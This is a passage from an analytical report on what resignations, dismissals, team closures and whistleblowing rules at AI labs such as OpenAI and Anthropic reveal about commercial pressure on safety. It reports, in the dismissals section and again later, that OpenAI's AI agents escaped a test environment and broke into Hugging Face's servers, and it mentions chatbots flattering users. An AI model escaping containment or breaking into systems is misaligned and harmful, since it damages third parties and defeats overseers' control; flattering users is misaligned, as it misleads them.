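Researchers have tested these ideas on ordinary companies, where corrected accounts and regulators' penalties later show which companies broke the rules. *The Economic Consequences of Financial Misreporting* covers 374 cases in which companies had to correct materially wrong accounts between 2007 and 2015. It measures turnover by the stock options employees forfeited, since people usually forfeit options when they leave. Compared with the years before the misreporting began, turnover was 13% higher while the misreporting was still hidden and 30% higher after the company announced the correction.

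Some employees therefore seem to have left because of what they knew. But a 13% increase would raise the example lab's departures from 30 to 34 a year, and chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about five. An outsider watching one company would probably not notice the increase. The invented figure of 50 departures at the unhealthy lab makes turnover look far more revealing than it was in these cases.

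Growth in a company's total headcount can also hide departures. Choi and Gipper (2019) compared American companies that had committed serious accounting fraud with similar companies that had not. Staff left the fraudulent companies at a 12% higher rate during and after the fraud, yet total employment at those companies grew while the fraud was under way.

Departures by directors may reveal more, since directors can see information that most staff can't. *Go before the whistle blows*, by Gao, Kim and colleagues, found that outside directors of fraudulent companies left at an unusually high rate before the fraud was discovered. They were more likely to leave when the fraud was serious, such as invented transactions, according to Delve's *Higher turnover among boards of directors is linked to corporate fraud*. The researchers didn't interview the directors, who may have left because they feared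 for their reputations or because they disapproved of the fraud.

Turnover can also predict trouble by causing it. *Accounting staff turnover may lead to future financial reporting problems* (Richter, 2026) reports on a study of more than 1,600 companies from 2008 to 2021, which found that those that replaced more of their accounting staff later had more misstated accounts and late filings. The researchers attribute this to lost skill. *Audit Personnel Turnover, Auditor Labor Market, and Audit Quality* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 200,708 auditors' résumés and finds the same link among the clients of big audit firms. The link was stronger when the auditors who left were more experienced. An AI lab that loses its best testers to higher offers may likewise launch worse models, even if none of the testers left in protest.

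Employees give up much less by writing a review than by resigning, and those who stay can write one too. Campbell and Shang (2021), in *Tone at the Bottom*, used a program to learn which words in Glassdoor reviews were more common at companies that later committed violations. The data covered more than 4,000 public companies from 2008 to 2016 and a vocabulary of more than 11,500 words, according to Wadds' *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*. Campbell and Shang then tested the program on data it had not learned from and found that the words improved predictions even after accounting for company size, performance, press coverage, industry and past violations. The method was most useful for predicting violations further ahead, especially at companies with little history of misconduct.

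That last finding is encouraging for judging young AI labs, but a lab has far fewer reviews than a bank with thousands of branches, so a few angry or loyal employees can change the result. The program also learned from recorded violations, and a lab can make its chatbot more flattering without breaking any law.

### Leaving or objecting from inside

In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to a declining organisation. People can leave, which he called exit, or complain from within, which he called voice. Exit can weaken voice. If the parents who care most about a public school move their children to private ones, the school loses the people most likely to demand improvements, and its officials may welcome the drop in complaints.

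The same can happen at an AI lab. Suppose 60 of its 200 safety staff are seriously worried about its incentives, 30% of the worried staff leave each year, and managers replace them with people who aren't worried. Eighteen worried people leave in the first year but only about nine in the third, after which 21 remain. If a constant share of those leaving protest, the number of protests halves even though the company hasn't improved. A drop in protests may therefore be a bad sign. Outsiders can look for a policy change that would have satisfied the critics. If there isn't one, the critics have probably left or given up.

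High retention is also ambiguous, because people stay at companies that listen to them and at companies where everyone already agrees. Revelio Labs' *Employee Turnover And Firm Performance* describes research in which very high turnover preceded poor financial results and extremely low turnover could also be a warning sign.

Exit can also prompt the people who remain to speak up. Hirschman later studied East Germany in 1989, where citizens leaving for the West encouraged others to protest at home. Some crowds chanted that they wanted out, and others that they were staying. A well-publicised resignation could similarly make colleagues more willing to object, particularly if the person resigning names a decision that those colleagues can still reverse.

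One argument for staying is that an employee who resigns loses her access to meetings, documents and unfinished models, and the lab will probably replace her with someone less worried. If she stays, she may be able to change a decision before it affects users. OpenAI staff have forced Brockman to back down at least once. Staying also need not feel like a sacrifice. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980), later reflections that share the title of his book, Hirschman revised his earlier view that voice, or speaking up from within, is simply a burden.

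The case against staying is that her work helps the lab build its models faster, and her presence makes it look more responsible. Managers can also listen politely and do nothing, as they did when they launched HH despite the Model Behavior team's warning. Her objections carry more weight if managers believe she might leave, but that threat becomes less believable each time she accepts a decision she had called unacceptable. Her shares give her a reason to keep accepting such decisions, because more of them vest as long as she stays. She could reduce that problem by choosing in advance which decision would make her resign and telling a friend outside the company.

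## Departures from AI labs since 2020 and the reasons given

Most people who left AI labs in protest accused the labs of putting products ahead of safety, or revenue ahead of users and honest research. A few made claims that outsiders could later check. Many others left without complaint, or with a complaint that fits several explanations for their departure.

### Products ahead of safety

Dario Amodei resigned as OpenAI's vice president of research in December 2020, and he and several colleagues founded Anthropic the next year. OpenAI wished them well and wrote that their project would probably focus less on products and more on research. Anthropic has since presented itself as the more safety-minded company, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In a 2024 interview, Amodei said he hadn't left over commercialisation, which he had helped with, or over OpenAI's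 deal with Microsoft. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to do these things and preferred to pursue his own vision with people he trusted.

Whatever pay Anthropic's founders gave up by leaving OpenAI, each now has Anthropic shares worth about $20 billion at the listing price. Anthropic now also faces strong commercial pressures. The founders' departure is good evidence that they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders, but poor evidence about OpenAI's commercial incentives.

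Jan Leike criticized OpenAI more directly. In July 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI promised the team 20% of its existing computing resources. Leike resigned in May 2024, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o. He wrote that his team had struggled to get compute, and Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

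Replying to Leike, Altman agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". In a longer answer, *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, Altman and Brockman (2024) wrote that nobody had a proven playbook for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people. They said they weighed feedback carefully.

People who knew the team told Fortune later that month that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for compute and never supplied anything close to 20%. Safety research competes directly with paying customers for compute, because a chip running a safety experiment can't serve them at the same time. Leike soon joined Anthropic, so he may have lost little money by leaving. But the credibility of his claim doesn't depend on how much he sacrificed, because other people confirmed it.

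Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had resigned a month earlier. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it reached AGI, and he risked most of his family's wealth to stay free to say so. That August he told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were still at OpenAI. He thought the others were "individually giving up" rather than coordinating their departures.

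Ordinary turnover probably doesn't explain these departures. If each of the 30 people had an 18% chance of leaving in a year, as SignalFire's figures suggest for OpenAI's newer staff, the chance of losing 14 or more would be about one in 3,400. If each had a 36% chance, it would be 15%. The one-in-3,400 estimate is too low, since colleagues influence one another's decisions and Kokotajlo drew attention to this group because so many had left. The count of departures also comes from him.

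Office politics could explain many of the departures. Sutskever voted to remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, but Altman returned within days. Staff close to Sutskever may then have expected less support, regardless of the company's commercial aims.

Two OpenAI co-founders who left in 2024 were also more positive than Leike. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI. John Schulman, who went to Anthropic, wrote that a lack of support for alignment research, which tries to make AI follow human intentions, was not his reason for leaving. But a polite farewell is easy to write, and OpenAI's contracts at the time discouraged criticism, so their statements weaken Leike's account only a little.

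Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, gave milder reasons when he left in October 2024. He wanted to publish more freely and to work on questions that affect the whole industry. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for AGI, and he thought OpenAI's leaders would agree. Consistent with those reasons, he later founded a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI labs. The limits on what he could publish as a company researcher may have had little to do with revenue.

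Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that they cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that two Anthropic employees, one of them a senior colleague, publicly agreed with him. Anthropic did not immediately comment, but it had recently promised to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

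The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's letter with uniting three senators with very different views on AI behind one bill. This shows how persuasive he was but doesn't establish whether he was right. He left ten weeks before Anthropic's listing, so he probably lost any unvested shares, but their value is not public.

Coxon named no particular decision that rivalry had distorted, but the chief executives have since conceded part of his point. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down and that Altman backed the plan. Calling for all the labs to slow down together amounts to admitting that it is hard for one to do so alone.

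### Revenue ahead of users or honest research

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020. Managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. Google said the paper had ignored relevant research. Gebru replied with conditions for staying. Google treated her reply as a resignation, but she said she was fired. She and her co-authors later published the paper. Google already used such models in its search engine, so it had a commercial interest in the subject, but nobody has shown that this interest determined its actions.

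Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. In a parting message, which Wired reported in December, he wrote that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. Others told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. The company also said it had widened the scope of its economic research.

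A lab that sells AI to employers has an obvious reason not to publish evidence that AI destroys jobs. But outsiders can't count the papers OpenAI chose not to publish, so they can't tell how much this incentive affected its decisions. Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI, so money is unlikely to have been his motive.

Cunningham and Zoë Hitzig co-wrote OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT with five others. Hitzig resigned over advertising in February 2026, five months after Cunningham. They may have influenced each other as colleagues, but they objected to different decisions. Her forecast that OpenAI would loosen its advertising rules has proved partly right.

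In early January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy team. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tech Brew, the company accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT hold sexual conversations with adults, and had raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

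In March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely, which brought the company closer to her position, at least for a time. The reversal doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed her, because she could have been right about adult mode and still have broken a rule. Only evidence about the discrimination complaint could show why, and that evidence is not public.

### Departures with more than one explanation

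Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned the same week as Hitzig. He wrote in a public two-page letter that the world was in peril from several connected crises and that he planned to study poetry. He described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", but he saw them in himself and in society as well as at Anthropic.

His letter named no product or decision, so nobody can check whether commercial pressure affected one. He was lead author of the unflattering study of risky Claude conversations, which Anthropic let him publish just weeks before he left. That is some evidence that the company tolerated candour about its product.

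Tony Wu left xAI on the Monday of that week and Jimmy Ba on the Tuesday, by which point half of its founding members had left. SpaceX had bought the company a week earlier, and takeovers often lead to changes in leadership. Elon Musk suggested that he had pushed them out. If he did, their departures reveal little about what they thought of xAI.

Some people who leave a lab later return. Barret Zoph and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced on the same day in September 2024 that they were leaving, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Murati had often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team, so outsiders could easily have read the departures as a protest. Zoph joined her start-up, Thinking Machines, but he and two colleagues returned to OpenAI in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), so whatever had made him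 leave, he found OpenAI acceptable by then.

Andrea Vallone moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in the same month. TechCrunch's *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* reports that she was a senior safety researcher who specialised in how models respond to users with mental health problems. Few people who have left a lab worked so directly on user welfare. She may have left because she disliked the pressure to make ChatGPT warmer, or because Anthropic offered her a better job, but the move alone doesn't show which.

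### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on its own investigation of the break-in.

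OpenAI has not published specific reasons for dismissing the three. The table lists the reasons they say they heard, as reported in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason the employee reports | Employee's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
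| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | Investigated the break-in | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Jasmine Wang | Managed safety programmes | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked |

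Korbak said that he received nothing in writing and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They asked the company to honour its promise to let outside evaluators work inside it, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to keep safety staff free to talk with outside researchers. They wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They denied having leaked concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information.

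Balesni made the plainest accusation about incentives, writing that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the three people's recommendations.

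OpenAI described the violations slightly differently to Fortune and NPR. It told Fortune about a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR. It told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that some of it involved that work. OpenAI's position on that point is closer to what Korbak and Balesni say they heard than its public statement suggests.

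Two of the three had investigated the break-in. This would be unsurprising even if OpenAI's account is true, because people who work with outside investigators have the most chances to break a rule about sharing documents. It looks suspicious because they are also the most likely to annoy a company that wants to hide something. But OpenAI had let METR examine internal records, and METR had published a detailed report.

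Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so safety work can catch up. More than 1,000 staff at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for this in July, and Altman supported a slowdown in September, so OpenAI probably didn't dismiss her for that idea alone. Her reported explanation covers why she had access to the executive's email, but not whether she used that access after she no longer needed it.

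Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said, in an account thezvi relayed in *OpenAI #8*, that he had shared a safety document with outside researchers for feedback after removing anything sensitive. He had also complained to the board about weak security, but OpenAI denied that it fired him for those complaints.

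In both years, a safety researcher and OpenAI disagreed about what staff may share outside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) also treats the October case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators. Unclear rules could have caused that dispute without any commercial motive, but a company can also use unclear rules to dismiss people it wants to remove.

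OpenAI has not disclosed what information Korbak, Wang and Balesni mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. OpenAI says it is still committed to using outside auditors, but the three fear it will use their dismissal to end METR's work or restrict what auditors can see. Their account will become more plausible if METR's access shrinks.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety team and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He was therefore well placed to compare how carefully OpenAI had prepared its products. TechCrunch reported no connection between his resignation and the three dismissals, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee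 Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

Robinson argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. The company calls this "iterative deployment". He wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as models become more capable. He wanted AI labs to copy nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one mistake can't cause a disaster. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but said the company "sprints from one launch to the next".

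OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week it shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed its safety tests. The decision is evidence that OpenAI does not always put a launch first, though Robinson's complaint about haste concerns its usual practice.

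Events had already supported part of his argument. OpenAI developed better checks for flattery only after releasing the April 2025 GPT-4o update. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so OpenAI's trial and error had become dangerous even before a launch.

Robinson's explanation involves habit as well as incentives. A company that succeeded by releasing early and fixing problems later might keep doing so even if nobody's bonus depended on it. But competition and revenue targets make the habit hard to change, because slow planning delays income. How much pay Robinson gave up is not public.

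### Teams that OpenAI closed or reorganised

OpenAI has closed or reorganised at least four teams concerned with safety or its mission.

| Team | Task | What happened | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Control of AI smarter than people | Closed in May 2024, after ten months | Its work would continue across the research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Preparation for AGI | Closed in October 2024, when Brundage left | Its members would join other teams |
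| Mission Alignment | Promotion of OpenAI's mission | Closed in early 2026, with seven staff moving elsewhere | Its research was "wrapping up", said its leader, Joshua Achiam |
| Preparedness | Assessment of catastrophic risks | Reportedly closed in July 2026 | OpenAI denies closing it |

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had ended its Preparedness team, and *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. OpenAI reportedly called the change streamlining before a stock-market listing. After the report appeared, the company said the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff now handle different risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Nobody seems to have lost a job.

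Platformer's 2024 column *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how such teams tend to end. Executives lose enthusiasm, commercial incentives take over and the team's funding shrinks. When its members complain, the company breaks up the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. The column cites Meta before Frances Haugen became a whistleblower and Google's AI ethics team after Gebru's departure as examples. Superalignment fits this description well because it ran short of compute before it closed. Mission Alignment is a less clear case because the team of seven may have finished its work.

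Reorganisation can also change incentives. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed safety under a research leader. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that this is risky, because a leader responsible for both research and safety can show progress on an AI model's abilities much more easily than on its safety.

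The merger could also help safety staff, who would see new models earlier and might get compute more easily. The best available test is whether they can still stop a launch. They could at least once, when OpenAI shelved the Astra model two months after the reported end of the Preparedness team. By contrast, the Model Behavior team had failed to stop the HH version of ChatGPT in 2025.

### How much the cases reveal

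Leike provided the strongest evidence that commercial priorities harmed safety work. He said his team was short of computing power, which costs money. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a specific share, and other people confirmed that the team hadn't received it. Hitzig provided the strongest evidence about revenue, because she predicted how the incentive would affect OpenAI, and the company later loosened many of the rules she had in mind.

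Cunningham and Robinson offer weaker support. Both could see the work they criticised, and Wired had other sources for Cunningham's complaint. But Robinson's reported criticisms don't include a specific test that OpenAI skipped to meet a launch date. Coxon and Sharma were probably sincere, since neither had an obvious reason to invent his fears, but outsiders can learn little from them about how any particular decision was made.

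The dismissals have attracted far more attention than the public evidence justifies. Beiermeister, Korbak, Wang and Balesni may all have lost their jobs for inconvenient opinions, or some of them may have broken rules that any company would enforce. Outsiders have little reason to change their view of OpenAI's incentives until someone releases the investigators' findings.

OpenAI also accounts for most of the named cases, which could make it look worse than it is. Five people in this section (Leike, Kokotajlo, Cunningham, Hitzig and Robinson) resigned from OpenAI with a complaint about its priorities, and two (Sharma and Coxon) resigned from Anthropic with a broadly similar complaint. But Zeki's estimates imply that OpenAI lost three times as large a share of its staff as Anthropic did in 2025. If the labs were the same size and the same fraction of leavers protested at each, OpenAI would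 have three times as many protests as Anthropic. Anthropic was also much smaller in 2024, when Leike and Kokotajlo spoke out. Turnover alone could therefore explain the gap between the two labs, although discontent may be one cause of that turnover.

Some of the critics and commentators have an interest in how OpenAI compares with Anthropic. Leike criticised OpenAI before he joined Anthropic, but he now has a stake in Anthropic's reputation. The Platformer writer who reported the end of Mission Alignment discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.

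OpenAI's promises may also have made protests more likely. Leike could hold OpenAI to its pledge of 20% of its compute because the pledge was public, and people who joined for the company's mission had reason to feel betrayed. Google employs far more people, and DeepMind has been losing researchers quickly, but few of them have left with an open letter. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, quit Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, he said the company had acted responsibly. None of the cases here comes from Meta's AI lab, and the two xAI founders left with friendly posts. Staff who expected less from their employer may have less to protest about, even if its commercial incentives are just as strong.

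## Why staff stay silent: contracts, dismissal and whistleblower law

A lab may have few public critics because it treats its users well or because it keeps people quiet. In the earlier example of a lab with 200 safety staff, where leavers could speak freely, a year without any protest lowered an outsider's estimate of the probability that the lab had bad incentives from 30% to 1%. If contracts and fear silenced nine in ten would-be protesters at every lab, a quiet year would lower the estimate only to 23%. If they did so only at labs with bad incentives, a quiet year would raise it to 55%, because quiet years would be more common at those labs than at others.

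Complaints inside a company can be a good sign. *AI Companies*, a campaign page from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helps people in AI labs raise concerns, cites a 2020 study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American public companies. Companies whose staff filed more reports faced fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. This may be because well-run companies invite more complaints, but even then a lack of complaints would not be reassuring.

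### Exit agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, saw the agreement and published its terms on 17 May. She wrote that the ban lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

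Many companies offer severance pay in return for silence, and departing employees who refuse lose only that extra money. OpenAI threatened to reclaim pay that people had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out that OpenAI's clause would also have stopped former staff from criticising the company even on the basis of publicly known facts.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement, with nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He had written online about giving up the money before Vox published its report. People who signed could not lawfully have written about the agreement, so the public could learn of it only if someone refused to sign or leaked it.

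The day after the report, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have existed. He also said he had been unaware of it, as Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. They carried Altman's signature, though that doesn't prove he had read the provision. Vox also found that in two cases OpenAI had given departing employees seven days to decide whether to sign, which is little time to find a lawyer when millions of dollars are at stake.

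On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from the clause, but not those whose agreements bound both sides not to criticise each other. *OpenAI Fallout*, a forum post, questioned whether some prominent safety staff had ever received the message, and people still under the contract could not have said that they were.

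OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity, but the threat may still have done harm. The company had no need to carry it out if the people who feared losing their shares signed and kept quiet.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had included them by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said their routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and that the company had been removing them since June and had never tied them to vested equity. He also told former staff that they could say they had signed such terms, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this.

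An employee who left and refused Anthropic's terms therefore risked losing severance pay but not shares already earned. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would not enforce old agreements against people who raised safety concerns. Someone who complained that Claude flattered its paying customers would be covered only if Anthropic counted flattery as a safety concern.

### Pressures that remain

Staff who can criticise their employer still have to keep its secrets, and they may not know which information is secret. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which sets out how staff can complain, lists "mishandling restricted data" and unauthorised disclosure to outsiders as misconduct. An employee who is unsure whether a fact is restricted is safe only if they keep quiet. Forlini reported that the three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed last autumn over sensitive information said their former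 colleagues were now afraid to speak.

Contracts can keep staff silent even when no court would enforce them. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The office found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage whistleblowing because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable.

Equity gives a private company further influence over its staff. According to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), engineers at Anthropic reported median pay of about $557,000 a year before the company listed, 44% to 57% of it in equity. A critic at OpenAI, which has not yet listed, may have valuable shares but little cash for a lawyer.

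For some employees, dismissal also threatens their right to stay in the country. Holders of an H-1B, a US work visa tied to an employer, generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave. A researcher on this visa with children in an American school may therefore accept decisions that a colleague who is a US citizen would resign over.

Few companies train frontier models, and people move between them often, so a reputation for leaking can hurt someone's chances of being hired at another. One employee in AIWI's anonymous survey expected official complaints to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" instead of dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone attended training on how to report concerns. AIWI selected the quotations it published, so they don't show how common these fears are.

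Notice periods and non-compete clauses can delay a move to a rival. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind held some staff in Britain to non-competes of six months, or a year for senior researchers, often on full pay. A year is a long time away from frontier research, and an employee on paid leave still owes the company loyalty and confidentiality. California doesn't enforce non-competes against employees, so employees there can leave OpenAI or Anthropic for a rival more easily.

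### Why labs need some secrecy

Labs have good reasons to keep many things confidential. A rival could copy an unpublished training method, and a criminal could use a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards. Logs of harmful chats may contain users' most private writing. Since its listing, Anthropic has had to control financial information that could move its share price. Researchers may write more frankly about a model's faults if they don't expect their notes to appear in the press.

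These reasons justify requiring staff to keep particular facts secret, but not banning criticism, because a former employee can say that OpenAI puts revenue ahead of users without revealing any training method. The line is harder to draw when the confidential fact is also the evidence of harm, such as a test result showing that a new model makes lonely people lonelier. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs have lobbied against laws that contained whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. A law can reduce that risk by protecting reports to a regulator but not publication.

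### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies to accept four principles. OpenAI's January 2026 policy shows how far the company has adopted them.

| The letter's demand | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| No contracts that ban criticism about risks, and no retaliation through vested pay | Dropped the clause and the threat to equity in 2024 |
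| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Anonymous line run by its Compliance team, which can alert a board committee; staff may contact regulators; no independent body |
| Freedom to raise concerns publicly while protecting trade secrets | Encourages internal debate; mentions protection for public statements only in the EU |
| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes fail | Protection only in the EU, under limited conditions |

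The fourth demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee who wrongly concludes that the other routes have failed could publish something dangerous. The letter partly addresses this concern by saying that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. But the demand gives staff little protection if the company alone decides what is adequate.

### What reviewers found in the labs' policies

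OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that Anthropic followed in December 2025, but only with a policy for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing dangerous capabilities. An employee worried about chatbots flattering users or making them lonelier would find little help in it. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by late January 2026.

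The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, scored the companies' whistleblowing policies in November 2025, before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI last revised its own. Its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google an average of 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0, on items scored out of 10. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar averages but very different scores for how easy the policy was to find (10 for OpenAI, 0 for Anthropic) and the range of people it protected (3 for OpenAI, 10 for Anthropic).

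OpenAI expanded its policy on raising concerns from three pages to thirteen in January. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version fully or partly met eight of the group's thirteen recommendations and called it the most comprehensive policy of any frontier lab. The policy now has a separate category for AI safety concerns and gives the Compliance team a central role. But it doesn't show how independent that team is from executives, offers no appeal, and doesn't establish that an employee could enforce its promises in court.

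AIWI also warns insiders that people who reported internally bring more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases. But most people report internally first, as did three-quarters of those who received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, in 2021. Nobody can tell from the 90% figure which route is riskier without knowing how many people report each way.

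### What the law protects

Most American employees work "at will", which means an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower laws usually forbid retaliation for reporting a suspected crime or breach of regulations, but they often don't protect someone who reports dangerous conduct that is legal. Sayidali and colleagues note that New York is an exception among the states. The federal law that covers warnings about "substantial and specific" dangers protects only government employees.

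Financial law protects staff in some cases. The SEC forbids companies to impede reports to it, including through confidentiality agreements, and one such case ended in an $18 million penalty. Former OpenAI insiders asked the SEC to investigate the company's exit agreements. Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company went public, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders. The act would protect an employee who reported that Anthropic had hidden a product's harms from investors, but not one who complained only about the harms.

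California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Covered employees can report breaches of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can act. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides in separate conversations would probably not meet this definition.

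SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and brief directors every quarter. AIWI found no commitment to those updates or briefings in OpenAI's policy, though the company may provide them anyway.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would go further. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of federal law or a substantial and specific danger. They could report to a manager, a regulator or Congress. An employee would have to show only that the report contributed to the retaliation, and could win reinstatement and double back pay. Contracts could not waive these rights.

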